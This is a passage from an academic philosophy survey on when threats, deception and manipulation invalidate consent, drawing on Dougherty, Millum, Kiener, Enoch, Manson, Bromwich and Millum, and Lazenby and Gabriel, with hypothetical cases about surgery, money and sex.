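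The third condition excludes complaints that have nothing to do with incentives, such as the humiliation of the club owner whose spouse demands entry. Dougherty also applies it to a case in which Uncool promises not to make even legitimate threats, then threatens a boycott. He thinks the owner's consent is still valid. This verdict is less secure than the others, since Uncool had promised not to put this kind of pressure on her.

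The principle handles blackmail better than Wertheimer's account does. Suppose a blackmailer has a racist email from a politician and will send it to the media unless the politician lets the blackmailer look at him naked. The politician would have no complaint if the blackmailer simply published the email. But he can complain that the blackmailer made publication depend on his refusal, which is all the principle requires. Dougherty admits that he can't explain why the politician has this complaint.

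More generally, the principle makes consent invalid when a threat wrongs someone in a certain way, but it relies on a separate account of which threats do so. Dougherty denies that this is circular, because it is generally wrong to control people by threatening to smash their glasses, whether we want them to consent to something or to mow our lawn. One candidate for the separate account is Lovett's (2024) view, in *The Egalitarian Objection to Coercion*, that coercion is objectionable because it subordinates the victim to the coercer. That view would have to explain why Uncool subordinates the owner by threatening slander but not by threatening a boycott that would cost her just as much.

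### The Authorization Principle

Because the first two conditions refer to "someone" and not to Y, the principle covers threats from third parties and gives the right result in Third-Party Acquiescence. But without an exception, it would also make Victim's consent invalid in Crockery Dilemma. Dougherty considers accepting this, since Bystander might still act permissibly, like a doctor who does what a patient too drunk to consent would want. But he thinks most people would say that Victim does consent, so he adds the Authorization Principle, under which Y has X's valid consent to do A if X sincerely authorises Y to do A as an extension of her own agency, in circumstances that Y can't control. X's request is sincere if, all things considered, she wants Y to do A, given the options available.

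We can now work through Crockery Dilemma:

- Victim consents only because Bully will otherwise smash her vase, so the first condition holds.
- She has a legitimate complaint against Bully, who has no right to make the safety of her vase depend on what happens to her teapot.
- Her complaint is about her incentives, since she would have no reason to give up the teapot without the threat. Her consent is therefore defeasibly invalid.
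- If she could control Bystander's actions directly, she would have him smash the teapot, because she would rather keep the vase. Bystander can't stop Bully. So she sincerely authorises him, the exception applies, and her consent is valid.

In Third-Party Acquiescence, the last step fails. If Victim could control Stranger's actions, she would get him not to touch her, because her request has already saved her glasses. The step also fails whenever the person making the threat is the one who receives the consent, because a victim who could control that person's actions would make them withdraw the threat.

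### Whether consent under a third party's threat can be fully valid

Much of the recent debate concerns a case of Millum's called Tattoo. Coercer will beat Victim up unless she gets a tattoo at Recipient's parlour. Recipient has no particular wish to tattoo her but has no other way to prevent the beating, and she tells him she would rather have the tattoo. It seems clearly permissible for him to tattoo her.

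Millum nevertheless thinks Victim's consent is invalid, because Coercer has in effect made the decision for her. In his view, Recipient may act on invalid consent if doing so is a reasonable joint decision, in which each takes the other's viewpoint as seriously as their own. Kiener (2021), in *Consenting Under Third-Party Coercion*, objects that such a decision is just valid consent, because it requires Victim's request, forbids Recipient to control her, and releases him from his duty. He adds that Victim could not reasonably resent Recipient or demand an apology from him, as she could if he had wronged her. He concludes that her consent is fully valid. Gerver (2021), in *Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, reaches the same result. She holds that consent under a third party's threat is valid if the consent-receiver gives the person every option he owes her and no autonomy-reducing option that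 he has a duty not to offer.

In *Consenting Under Coercion*, Bajaj and Tomlin (2023) agree that people in Recipient's position may act, but deny that the consent is fully valid. They focus on consent to sex, where the stakes are much higher. In their first case, X will kill Y unless she has sex with Z. In their second, X will kill Y unless she agrees to have sex with Z, so her agreement alone will save her. In both cases, Z knows of the threat and can't stop X, and Y agrees. Bajaj and Tomlin think Z may act on her agreement in the first case but seriously wrongs her if he does so in the second.

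They explain this by saying that consent under severe coercion is at most partially valid, meaning that it weakens the consent-receiver's duty without removing it. In the first case, Z's reason to save Y's life outweighs the weakened duty, though it would not have outweighed the full duty if she had refused. In the second, he has no comparable reason, so even the weakened duty outweighs his reasons to act.

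Bajaj and Tomlin argue that their rivals have trouble with the second case. Suppose Z promises Y that he won't have sex with her if she consents to it. He then seems to give her every option he owes her, so on Gerver's account her consent should be valid, but only as long as he doesn't act on it. That would be like lending someone your car on Tuesday on condition that he doesn't borrow it on Tuesday. Gerver denies that the consent here is valid, but Bajaj and Tomlin don't see how her account allows her to.

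Dougherty's account gives the right verdict, because Y does not sincerely request the sex. But Bajaj and Tomlin ask why a sincere request should be needed here when it isn't needed elsewhere. If Joan asks to come in and Andrew coldly answers "If you must", she has his permission even though he would rather she stayed outside. Bajaj and Tomlin think Dougherty confuses giving someone a reason to act with removing a barrier to acting. A patient's consent removes the barrier to an operation, but the reason to operate is that she needs the operation.

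They also argue that if Y's consent in the first case were fully valid, we would have to say that X had forced her into fully consensual sex, which seems mistaken and insulting. They think Z acts permissibly but still wrongs her and should regret it.

One objection to partial validity is that it takes away some of Y's control, because she can't make it the case that Z doesn't wrong her, even if she wants to. Bajaj and Tomlin reply that the traditional view also takes something away, because it doesn't let her say "I consented and you wronged me". They add that control over who wrongs us can't be the whole point of consent, since people can wrong us in this way only if they already have duties that depend on our consent.

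More seriously, the account seems wrong about smaller matters. It implies that the tattooist wrongs Victim by doing what she asks, and Kiener's point about apologies is strong evidence against this. Bajaj and Tomlin discuss a version of the crockery case in which the owner doesn't care whether she loses the teapot or the vase. If she asks the bystander to smash the teapot, her request gives him the extra reason he needs. If she says only that he can smash it if he likes, they think he shouldn't, though they accept that intuitions will differ.

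In *Contrastive Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, Enoch (2024) suggests a way to describe these cases without saying that the person who helps does anything wrong. He argues that we always consent to one thing rather than another. Suppose Badguy threatens to beat up Goodguy, who hires a bodyguard. Goodguy consents to paying the fee rather than going unprotected, but not to paying it rather than never facing the threat. Which contrast matters depends on what Goodguy is entitled to from the person relying on his consent. The bodyguard may keep the fee because he doesn't owe Goodguy a life without Badguy's threats. Badguy does owe him that, so if Goodguy sues him for the fee, Badguy can't defend himself by saying that Goodguy agreed to pay it.

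On this view, Y in the first case consented to sex rather than death, but not to sex rather than having neither sex nor death. Z may rely on the first consent, but X may not, because he owed her a life without the threat. X has therefore forced her into sex to which, as far as he is concerned, she did not consent. This explains why the phrase "fully consensual" is insulting, without implying that Z wronged her by saving her life. Z may still feel deep regret, as people often do about their part in a harm they could not prevent. Partial validity is more useful where the person receiving consent bears some responsibility for the threat, and Enoch allows for degrees of validity in those cases.

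### When the beneficiary made no threat

*Exploitation in International Paid Surrogacy Arrangements* describes someone whose assailant will kill him unless he "donates" a kidney to the assailant's sister. His consent is invalid, unlike that of a cancer patient who agrees to nasty treatment to stay alive. This is true even if the sister, who will benefit from his consent, has not threatened anyone.

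Consent can be valid even if the person who receives it benefits from someone else's threat, as when a threatened person agrees to pay a bodyguard. Kiener distinguishes consent that someone obtains by coercion from consent that coercion merely motivates. In his view, a consent-receiver obtains consent by coercion if he makes the threat or collaborates in it, exploits it, or helps it succeed by denying the victim a way out that he could have offered without an unreasonable burden on himself. A tattooist who charges Victim five times the usual price exploits Coercer's threat, so her consent to the price is invalid, but her consent to the tattoo is still valid. If he could have made Coercer back down with a phone call and refused to make it, her consent to the tattoo would be invalid too.

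The condition about reasonable cost improves on Dougherty's exception. Kiener imagines that Recipient could save Victim with a smaller, less painful tattoo, but only by suffering severe physical harm himself. Victim would choose that option if she controlled his actions, so he is not acting as an extension of her agency when he offers only the larger tattoo. But he does not owe her such a sacrifice, and her consent to the larger tattoo seems valid.

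Knowing about a threat can change what the consent-receiver owes. In Enoch's example, Badguy threatens to beat Goodguy unless he gives money to a bystander. If the bystander knows this, he should take the money so that Goodguy escapes the beating, and return it when the danger has passed. Goodguy never consented to the bystander keeping it for good.

Not knowing about a threat does not always excuse the consent-receiver either. Kiener describes a woman who agrees to give her cousin a kidney only because her uncle is threatening her. The surgeon should have noticed the threat, and could have spoken to her alone and issued a confidential statement that she was not a suitable donor. Kiener thinks her consent is invalid, but on Owens's account it would be valid, because the surgeon neither made the threat nor knew about it.

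The accounts disagree most about people who receive consent without knowing, through no fault of their own, that it was coerced. Millum describes a man who innocently accepts $500 that a third party has forced a woman to give him. She later escapes and asks for it back. Millum thinks the man must return it because her consent was never valid. Enoch agrees that he must return it, but thinks her consent was valid when she gave it. Enoch compares the man to someone who finds a stash of money and later learns whose it is.

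The disagreement matters more for an operation, which can't be returned. Suppose Joan signs only because her husband has threatened her, and she hides this so well that even a careful surgeon wouldn't notice. Enoch's reasoning, like Kiener's, suggests that her consent is valid. Millum's view is more convincing here. The surgeon's good faith wouldn't make Joan's consent valid if she were delirious, and it seems equally irrelevant when she signs out of fear.

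Another of Kiener's cases supports the same conclusion. A man receives an envelope containing a stranger's online banking password and a video of her writing it down at gunpoint. She has since escaped, and he has no way to contact her. It would plainly be wrong for him to log in, although he has had no earlier opportunity to wrong her. Kiener prefers to say that the man would invalidate her consent by logging in, just as King Midas makes food inedible at the moment he turns it to gold. Enoch doubts that a later act can invalidate earlier consent without some further explanation. Kiener also offers a simpler fallback, close to Dougherty's view, on which coerced consent is invalid from the start but the recipient can make it valid by acting on it without helping the coercion succeed.

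Sometimes no particular person applies the pressure. Enoch suggests that sweatshop workers may validly consent to terrible conditions rather than unemployment, without consenting to those conditions rather than a job in a fairer economy. Whether a buyer can rely on their consent depends partly on whether the workers have a right to something better from that buyer. Injustice can also shape what people want. According to *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026), it is natural to think that such pressure makes consent less than fully effective when the pressure is strong, social and unjust, but it is hard to explain why it must be all three.

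Suppose Peter's nephew, rather than the provider, frightens him into accepting the recordings. If the provider finds out, it can protect Peter by accepting his agreement and leaving the recorder off. If the nephew would check, the provider can record and then delete everything. It may not keep the recordings for its own use, even though someone else made the threat. If it pays the nephew a commission for each agreement and deliberately avoids asking how he gets them, it is much closer to being his partner than a bystander.

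## Which deceptions defeat consent

Someone who gives in to a threat usually knows what she is agreeing to, but the victim of a lie often doesn't. If Joan's surgeon lies to her about an operation's death rate, she might sign the consent form without any pressure, yet few people would say that she has validly consented. But people also lie about their age, their income and their taste in music, and others sometimes agree to things because of those lies. It is hard to believe that all these agreements are invalid, but also hard to explain why only some of them would be.

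Most of the debate is about consent to sex, where deception is common and a great deal is at stake. But most of the arguments rest on general claims about consent, so they also apply to surgery, money and property.

### The deal-breaker argument

Dougherty (2013), in *Sex, Lies, and Consent*, attacks what he calls the Lenient Thesis. This is the view that it is only a minor wrong to deceive someone into sex about such things as your natural hair colour, your job or your romantic intentions. His argument has two premises:

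1. It is seriously wrong to have sex with someone without her valid consent.
2. Anyone who deceives another person into sex has sex with her without her valid consent.

It follows that deceiving someone into sex is seriously wrong. The serious wrong is the sex, not the lie itself.

He supports the first premise with the case of a man who has sex with a comatose patient. This would be seriously wrong even if it did her no physical harm and nobody ever found out, so harm can't be what makes it wrong. The better explanation is that she didn't consent. Most critics concentrate on the second premise.

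Dougherty uses "deceives into sex" only for deception that concerns the sexual encounter, including the people taking part in it, and that hides a deal-breaker. A deal-breaker is a fact that would have led the consent-giver to refuse, all things considered, had she known it. A fact she would merely have disliked doesn't count.

A lie also does not invalidate consent merely because it led to the encounter. Dougherty imagines someone who pretends to like a stranger's umbrella to start a conversation, which eventually leads to sex. They might never have spoken without the lie, but the stranger's consent is valid as long as knowing the compliment was insincere would not have changed her mind when she decided whether to have sex.

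Dougherty defends the second premise in three ways. One is the example of Victoria, a hippie who makes clear she will sleep only with someone who shares her love of peace and nature. Chloe has been a soldier and likes animals only for eating or hunting. She tells Victoria that she was a humanitarian worker and pretends to love animals, and they spend the night together. A defender of the Lenient Thesis would say that Chloe hid only peripheral features of the encounter, and that the core features are things like who the other person is and whether the act is really a medical procedure.

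Dougherty objects that a fixed list of core features would express a moral view about which reasons for refusing sex are good ones, and that each person should decide this for herself. If each person had her own list instead, the obvious way to draw it up would be to ask what would change her decision, and the list would then include every deal-breaker.

Dougherty also gives a non-sexual example. Aisha asks to leave her Chihuahua in his flat. She knows that he loathes Chihuahuas, so she says that her dog is a Great Dane, and he gives her the key. His agreement to let in a dog did not cover this one. That would be obvious if he had told her "no Chihuahuas", but Dougherty argues that he did not need to. It is enough that Aisha knew about his objection, or suspected it and lied in case she was right. Chloe is in the same position as Aisha.

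Dougherty's most ambitious argument rests on what he calls the Intentions Thesis, which holds that we waive only the rights we intend to waive. Someone who intends to buy a puppy does not intend to buy a rabid one, even if she has never thought about rabies. Similarly, when we consent, we intend to permit only a limited range of things, even though we never spell out the limits. If what happens has a feature that we oppose, all things considered, we have not consented to it, however trivial the feature is and however bad our reasons are for minding it. Dougherty accepts that a racist who is willing to sleep only with people of his own race has consented only to sex with them.

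This argument supports a broader conclusion than he needs, because it does not depend on deception. If a deal-breaking fact puts the act outside what the person permitted, her consent fails whether the other party lied about that fact, kept quiet about it or did not know it.

### Weak and strong deal-breakers

Manson (2017), in *How not to think about the ethics of deceiving into sex*, replies that some deal-breakers are stronger than others. Suppose a man dyes his hair because the woman he is pursuing doesn't want to sleep with older men. She finds him witty and attractive, and though she would have refused if she had known his age, in slightly different circumstances she might have decided that older men weren't so bad. Now suppose a man lies about his faith to a woman who would rather die than sleep with someone outside her religion. Almost nothing could have led her to agree if she had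 known the truth.

Manson argues that deception makes consent less voluntary by degrees, as pressure does, and invalidates it only when it hides a strong deal-breaker. He does not say how strong the deal-breaker must be, but he points out that theories of coercion face the same difficulty. His theory does not need a fixed list of core features to explain why lies about hair colour usually seem minor. Most people don't care very much about hair colour, but a lie about it could invalidate the consent of someone who did.

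Manson also argues that the Intentions Thesis, as Dougherty interprets it, makes far too much consent invalid. He describes a woman who is happy to have casual sex but wants a long courtship when she meets "the one". She sleeps with a man she takes to be handsome and shallow, but realises after a few more dates that he may be the one. If she had known what he was like, she would have waited. Dougherty's account implies that her consent was invalid and that the man wronged her, although he was not to blame. Manson thinks she simply regrets a valid decision. In his view, we can permit something even if we would not have permitted it had we known everything.

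Manson adds that consenting to a type of person is different from consenting to a particular person because of what you believe about him. A woman puts winter clothes in her yard under a sign offering them to the homeless. If someone with a home takes them, he wrongs her. But suppose instead that she keeps seeing an unkempt man wandering the streets at night, learns that his name is Bob, and leaves him a parcel of clothes with his name on it. Bob is a well-paid professor who pays no attention to his appearance. He can't work out why she is offering him clothes, but he takes them. Manson thinks Bob does nothing wrong and that her consent is valid, because she meant the clothes for him. Consent to surgery may be consent to a type of person, since any qualified surgeon would do, but consent to sex is usually consent to a particular person.

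The example is a good objection to the Intentions Thesis and shows that a false assumption does not invalidate consent by itself. But it does not show that someone who deliberately creates the assumption can rely on the resulting consent. If Bob had pretended to be homeless to get the parcel, it would still have had his name on it, but he would have a much weaker claim to the clothes.

### Disclosure and understanding

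Bromwich and Millum agree with Dougherty that a lie about a trivial deal-breaker can invalidate consent, but they reject his explanation. They imagine Owen and Riya, who hardly know each other and are about to have sex after a first date. Some fact about Owen would probably put Riya off, such as how he voted, what he watches on television or when he last washed his hands. So on Dougherty's account, Owen and Riya have good reason to suspect that one of them will not give valid consent. When a patient with a head injury seems confused, we expect the doctor to check that he is competent, even if this takes hours. By the same standard, Owen and Riya should spend at least an hour going through possible deal-breakers first, which is absurd.

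They credit a referee with raising a further problem for Dougherty. Riya might refuse if she learned about Owen's taste in television, but not if she also learned that he always stands up to bullies. Dougherty would have to explain why her consent depends on what she would do if she knew only the first fact rather than both.

Bromwich and Millum also object that, on Dougherty's account, consent could become valid afterwards. For example, if Riya discovers that Owen is married and finds that she no longer minds, she would now be happy to go along with what happened. This objection is weaker than the others, because Dougherty can reply that what Riya permitted depends on what she intended at the time, and changing her mind later doesn't alter that.

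They think Dougherty confuses what the consent-giver has to understand with what the consent-receiver has to disclose. In their view, a hidden deal-breaker invalidates consent because the consent-receiver failed to disclose it, not because the consent-giver failed to understand it. If the consent-receiver knows a fact that would change the consent-giver's decision, and has reason to think it would, he can illegitimately control her decision by lying about that fact, as the lying surgeon does.

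For example, Yadira wants $50 from Dashawn and knows that he is worried about refugees. She tells him that she is collecting for refugee children, but she plans to keep the money. Although Dashawn understands that he is handing over $50, his consent is invalid because Yadira has used false information to control what he does with his money.

*Understanding, Communication, and Consent* supports this view by comparing two versions of a drug trial. Miguel has advanced lung cancer and agrees to an experimental injection after his doctor tells him about two of its risks. If the injection has other risks that no scientist has thought of, his consent is still valid, since otherwise nobody could validly consent to a trial. If his doctor knows of a third risk and withholds it, Miguel's consent is invalid. Like Diego with his sore neck, Miguel understands the same things in both versions, so his understanding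 can't explain why his consent is valid in only one.

In another version, the doctor doesn't mention that the scientist running the trial has a bushy beard. Beards make Miguel so anxious that he would have refused to take part if he had known. His consent is valid because the doctor had no reason to think the beard mattered and so couldn't have used it to control him. It would also be valid if she withheld a risk that he had already learned about elsewhere. That would be disrespectful, but she would not have succeeded in controlling his decision.

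Bromwich and Millum use the idea of control to answer Manson. Suppose a woman would refuse to sleep with a married man, but would not have minded if her life had gone slightly differently. A married man tells her that he is single, and she sleeps with him because of the lie. He controlled her decision just as much as he would have if her objection had been unshakeable, because he only needed the lie to sway her as she actually was. They also reject Manson's comparison with threats. Whether a threat was too strong to resist depends on what it was reasonable for this person to resist in her actual situation, so how things might easily have been different is irrelevant.

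This reply is convincing, and Joan's case makes it stronger. A sensible person could decide either way about her operation, so the true death rate might be only a weak deal-breaker for her. Manson's theory would then imply that the surgeon can obtain valid consent by lying to Joan, but not by telling the same lie to a patient who is firmly opposed to such a risk. This seems wrong, because wavering people are the easiest to control with a lie.

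### Four deceptions compared

Dougherty usually reaches the same verdict as Bromwich and Millum when a surgeon lies about a serious risk. Suppose a surgeon lies to Joan about the death rate of an operation that kills one patient in ten. If she would have refused the operation had she known the truth, her consent is invalid on both accounts, since any surgeon has reason to think that the death rate matters. If she would have consented anyway, her consent is valid on both accounts, although the surgeon has still wronged her by lying.

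The accounts differ more over trivial lies. Suppose Owen is willing to sleep only with people who like his favourite band, and Riya pretends to like it. If he has told her how much this matters, the Intentions Thesis and Bromwich and Millum's account both imply that his consent is invalid, while Manson's account implies that it is probably valid. But suppose Riya was only being polite and had no reason to think Owen cared. The Intentions Thesis still implies that his consent is invalid, while Bromwich and Millum's account implies that it is valid. Theirs seems a better verdict, because she could not have been using the lie to control him.

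Many people will doubt that Owen's consent is invalid even if Riya knew, and surveys suggest that people often treat consent as valid despite a lie. They may doubt it partly because Dougherty treats deceiving someone into sex as similar in seriousness to having sex with someone who is unconscious. But we can reject that comparison and still think the consent was invalid. Schaber (*In defense of the lenient view*, 2021) agrees that there are good reasons to think deception about deal-breakers invalidates consent, but he denies that the resulting wrong is always serious.

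A false identity seems to be the clearest case of deception that invalidates consent, but it is hard to explain why. In *Deception and Consent*, Dougherty discusses Brian, who persuades Alice that he is the actor Robert Redford. Alice intends to have sex with the man in front of her, and that man is Brian. If this intention were enough for valid consent, impersonation could never invalidate consent to sex, because the victim always intends to have sex with the person in front of her. So how Alice thinks of him must matter. Manson can say that she consented to sex with Redford, not Brian.

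But this explanation doesn't work if the deceiver makes up an identity. Juan Pablo Roque was a Cuban spy who posed as a dissident in Florida and married Ana Margarita Martinez. One day he left and did not come back, and a few days later he appeared on television in Havana. Martinez's lawyer said that she would not have consented to sex if she had known. She had not mistaken Roque for another man, so we can't say that she consented to sex with someone else.

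Manson would have to ask how strongly Martinez objected to sleeping with a spy. Someone who relies on a list of core features would have to decide whether a husband's political allegiance is one of them. Bromwich and Millum's account gives the simpler answer that her consent was invalid because Roque hid the truth from her and had every reason to think it would make her refuse.

### Which facts matter

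A fact is material if hiding it can invalidate consent. On the narrowest test, only facts about the nature of the act are material. *Sexual Deception* (2023) describes Green's recent defence of this test, on which deception about surrounding facts may be a separate wrong but leaves consent valid. The test explains why a patient who thinks she is having a medical examination has not consented to sex. But it is hard to say what belongs to the nature of the act. If we describe an act as "sex with a married man", a husband who says he is single is lying about its nature. The test also wrongly counts consent as valid when the victim is deceived but knows exactly what the act is, as Joan does when she knows which operation the surgeon will perform and Dashawn does when he knows how much he is giving away.

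Tilton and Ichikawa (2021) make a related argument in *Not What I Agreed To*: the victims of some deceptions give valid consent, but not to the act that takes place. Conventions of meaning help determine what someone has agreed to, so a man who secretly removes his condom goes beyond the agreement, while one who tells a white lie does not. This describes the condom case naturally, but it is less useful for Joan, who seems to get exactly the operation she agreed to, with a different chance of dying from it.

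We could instead count a fact as material if it affects the consent-giver's interests. This test covers the death rate but not Yadira's lie, since Dashawn is $50 poorer whether the money goes to refugees or to her. The lie matters because he cares about refugees, even though what happens to them doesn't affect his own interests.

Another test is what a reasonable person would want to know. This is a sensible guide for a doctor who knows nothing unusual about her patient. But if the patient has told her that he won't take medicines made from pigs, she must not conceal that a capsule contains pork gelatine just because most patients wouldn't care.

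Under the but-for test, deception defeats consent if the person would have refused had she known the truth. This test fits best with the idea that the decision is hers to make. The umbrella lie shows that we should ask what she would have decided if she had known the truth when she consented, not whether the lie helped cause her consent. Lazenby and Gabriel (2017), in *Permissible Secrets*, describe someone with a phobia of spiders that she wishes she didn't have. Her partner uses make-up to cover a spider tattoo on his back. She would be too frightened to have sex with him if she knew about the tattoo, but she does not object to sleeping with him or to his hiding it. They conclude that we should ask what her will is opposed to, not simply what she would do. Dougherty likewise treats the but-for question as only a rule of thumb.

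Even with this correction, the test makes too many facts material. Jubb (2017), in *Consent and Deception*, worries that Dougherty's position extends to consent of every kind, because deception often helps to smooth social relations. Suppose, for example, that Jones leases Smith a car for $400 after misleading her during bargaining about the lowest price Jones would accept. Smith would have refused to pay $400 if she had known that Jones would take $300, so Jones has hidden a deal-breaker. Yet the agreement seems valid, and Dougherty himself says that deception of this kind seems fair.

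On Bromwich and Millum's account, only illegitimate control invalidates consent. Deception therefore invalidates consent only if it hides a deal-breaker and breaches a duty that the deceiver owes to the consent-giver. A seller who lies about whether a car's brakes work breaches such a duty, but one who bluffs about the lowest price they would take generally does not, because people who haggle accept that the other side may disguise how far it will go.

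Dougherty calls theories of this sort "duty-first" because they begin with what the consent-receiver owes. He contrasts them with "awareness-first" theories, which begin with what the consent-giver must know. He notes that duty-first theorists still have to say which duties matter. This is hardest when nobody has said anything false.

### Misleading truths and silence

A surgeon who leaves stroke off her list of risks controls a patient's decision as effectively as one who denies that stroke is a risk. Misleading someone with true words therefore invalidates consent whenever a lie to the same effect would. Silence can be misleading too. If people expect anyone with a sexually transmitted infection to mention it, an infected person who says nothing leads a partner to believe there is no infection.

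Whether consent is valid is less obvious when the consent-receiver did nothing to cause the false belief. In Lazenby and Gabriel's example, a friend tells Ikuyo that Jean-Luc thinks she is a Mormon and would not sleep with anyone who isn't. Ikuyo isn't a Mormon, and she is not responsible for his mistake. Jean-Luc doesn't ask about her religion, she doesn't correct him, and they have sex. Lazenby and Gabriel think she seriously wrongs him and his consent is invalid, even though she has not deceived him. This seems right, since she knew his decision depended on the mistake and took advantage of it.

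But people can't have a duty to reveal everything that might matter to someone else. Lazenby and Gabriel propose that the consent-giver has a right to a piece of information if and only if:

- it concerns a deal-breaker for her
- the consent-receiver's interest in keeping it private is not strong enough to give him a right to do so
- the consent-receiver knows it, or is responsible for not knowing it
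- she has not waived or forfeited her right to it.

Her consent is sufficiently informed if she has all the information to which she has a right.

The condition about privacy protects people like Emma, who suffered a violent sexual assault as a teenager and finds it extremely painful to talk about. Some men would refuse to sleep with her if they knew, but if she had to tell every new partner, she would have to keep reliving the assault. Lazenby and Gabriel conclude that she may keep it secret and that her partners' consent is valid. They say the same about Joseph, a mixed-race man who passes as white in the United States in 1900 and would risk losing his job and suffering violence if his lovers found out.

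Lazenby and Gabriel argue that Emma and Joseph don't have to protect their privacy by not having sex, because people also have an important interest in being able to pursue sexual relationships and should not have to give up their privacy to do so. Similarly, a gay surgeon in a homophobic town does not have to tell his patients that he is gay or stop operating on them.

They even allow someone to lie if silence would give the secret away, but only as far as needed to protect it. If your partner asks what you are thinking about while you are remembering an ex, you may say "nothing in particular", but not that you were imagining your wedding.

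The condition about waiving rights explains why couples don't need to go through a list of deal-breakers. On Lazenby and Gabriel's view, someone who asks no questions waives her right to any information that the other person couldn't reasonably be expected to think important to her. Liam therefore doesn't have to mention that he went to a private school, even if Miranda would have refused to sleep with him because of it, but Julia has to mention that she is married, because everyone knows that this often matters. Someone who has learned about an unusual objection, as Ikuyo had, can't rely on what people usually care about.

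*Elusive Consent* bases similar conclusions on what the consent-receiver is justified in believing. He must have good reason to believe that the other person would still agree if they knew all the facts. He can usually ignore remote possibilities, such as that his partner will sleep only with people born under Pisces. But he can't ignore an objection that is common in his society or that has come up in conversation.

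The privacy condition is the most open to dispute. Lazenby and Gabriel do not say exactly how to weigh one person's interest in secrecy against another's interest in knowing, and the answer will sometimes be unclear, but often it is clear enough. A surgeon may be embarrassed that she has performed Joan's operation only twice, but that matters much less than Joan's interest in knowing. Suppose Peter's provider asks to record what he says at home without mentioning that it will sell the recordings, and Peter doesn't think to ask. Many people would mind, so he hasn't waived his right to know, and the provider's wish to keep its business arrangements quiet is nothing like Emma's reason for secrecy. If he would have refused had he known, his consent is invalid.

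### Honest mistakes

Consent can rest on a mistake even when nobody has hidden anything. Candace asks to store some antique skis in Courtney's basement, and Courtney agrees. Neither knows that the skis once belonged to Stalin, and Courtney would have refused if she had known. Dougherty thinks Courtney's consent is invalid, although Candace is blameless. He argues that it would clearly be invalid if Candace had known about Stalin and about Courtney's objection to storing such things. Since whether Courtney consents depends on what is in her mind, not on what Candace knows, he concludes that her consent must be invalid in the original case too.

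Bromwich and Millum hold that Candace's knowledge matters. Candace could use the history of the skis to control Courtney's decision only if she knew it, so Courtney's consent is valid in the original case. Lazenby and Gabriel agree that a mistake nobody could have avoided leaves consent valid. They describe a woman who has sex without knowing that she has a sexually transmitted infection, and who would have refused if she had known. If every unknown deal-breaker invalidated consent, her consent would be invalid, and the partner she exposed to the infection would have wronged her. This is a strong reason to reject Dougherty's view of honest mistakes.

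However, an innocent mistake about what the other person is asking for can defeat consent. Suppose your neighbour asks to borrow your lawn blower, and you say yes because you think he said "lawn mower". He isn't to blame for taking the blower, but you have not agreed to lend it. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* notes that if he had asked to keep the blower, you would be entitled to ask for it back. Courtney made no such mistake, since she knew that Candace wanted to store those skis.

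Sometimes it is harder to tell what someone has agreed to. Vincent lets his doctor insert a needle for a muscle biopsy. He pictures a thin one, but she uses a needle so wide that he would have refused if he had seen it. His consent is valid if he took "needle" to mean any medical needle, but if he took it to mean only the thin type that doctors use to draw blood, he has not consented to the wide one.

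False beliefs about penalties may also be an exception. Dougherty (2020), in *Coerced Consent with an Unknown Future*, argues that consent is invalid if someone gives it because she believes she will otherwise suffer an illegitimate penalty, even if the belief is false and the consent-receiver neither caused it nor knows about it. For example, Joan might consent to an operation because she wrongly believes her surgeon will otherwise stop prescribing her heart drugs. Dougherty admits that this view is hard on a surgeon who acts in good faith. We can accept his view about Joan and still think Courtney's consent is valid, because Courtney knows she is free to refuse and merely lacks a fact that would have changed her mind, whereas Joan doesn't think she is free to refuse.

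Suppose, finally, that the surgeon gives Joan an accurate leaflet, but Joan's husband secretly replaces it with one that puts the death rate at one in a hundred. Joan signs because of the false figure, and the surgeon has no way of knowing. Bromwich and Millum's account suggests that her consent is invalid, because her husband has illegitimately controlled her decision. If Joan had simply misread the accurate leaflet, her consent would be valid, although she would be just as badly informed. Whether her consent is valid therefore depends on where her false belief came from, as it did for Diego, whose consent was valid when his friend didn't know about the danger and invalid when the osteopath did.

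## What manipulation is

Some ways of getting a person to agree involve neither a wrongful threat nor a false belief. For example, the surgeon sighs and tells Joan how let down she will feel if Joan refuses the operation. Many people would call this manipulation. To decide whether manipulation can invalidate consent, we first need to know what it is.

*The Ethics of Manipulation* (Noggle, 2018, revised 2026), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, begins with Irving, who wants Tonya to change her plans. He has tried giving her reasons and is unwilling to force her. He might instead charm her, nag her, exaggerate the advantages of his own plan, make her feel guilty, make her doubt her judgment, or threaten to sulk. We could reasonably call any of these manipulation. *An Elusive Concept* (Cohen, 2025) adds examples from an ordinary morning, such as setting your own alarm clock ten minutes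 fast, or telling a small girl that getting dressed before you do will prove she is grown up.

Philosophers usually contrast manipulation with both coercion and rational persuasion, but some influences are none of the three. Someone who wears a suit to a job interview neither coerces the interviewer nor gives her a reason to hire him, and few people would say he is manipulating her.

We could instead define manipulation as wrongful influence other than coercion. Allen Wood objects that moral arguments should point to facts about a situation that give us reason to condemn it. If "manipulative" just meant "wrongful", we couldn't explain what is wrong with the surgeon's sigh by calling it manipulative. Zimmerman made a similar complaint about moralised accounts of coercion. Most philosophers agree with the complaint when it is about manipulation, and look for a definition that leaves open whether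 manipulation is always wrong.

### Bypassing or undermining reason

Manipulation differs from rational persuasion, so it is natural to think that it bypasses the target's reason, but few influences do so completely. Tonya, for example, still thinks about what to do while Irving is nagging her. Subliminal advertising would be an exception if flashing the words "Drink Coke" across a cinema screen, too quickly for anyone to notice, made the audience buy Coke. That would clearly be manipulation, though subliminal advertising probably doesn't work this well.

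*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum 2019) defends a less demanding version, on which manipulation is hidden influence. The target isn't aware of how someone is influencing her, and couldn't easily find out by trying to understand what was affecting her decision. This definition covers misdirection and many uses of psychological biases. It also clearly separates manipulation from coercion and persuasion, which both happen in the open. A robber needs his victim to notice the threat, and someone who offers an argument needs the other person to follow it.

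But some manipulation is open. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, uses an example from Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father Mike thinks is too dangerous. He spends a weekend telling her that she will make her parents sick with fear if she goes, and she feels so guilty that she cancels. Janice may know perfectly well that Mike is guilt-tripping her. In another example, which Klenk takes from Moti Gorin, a man who wants a promotion tries to get his rival, a recovering alcoholic, to start drinking again. He drinks in front of her, offers her drinks, describes the pleasures of being drunk, and makes no secret of why.

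Some manipulators make their intentions obvious, such as a teenager who nags her parents for a new phone or adolescents who press a friend to smoke. These cases count against the view, which Radim Belohrad and Gregory Whitfield have suggested in different ways, that the only thing a manipulator must hide is his intentions.

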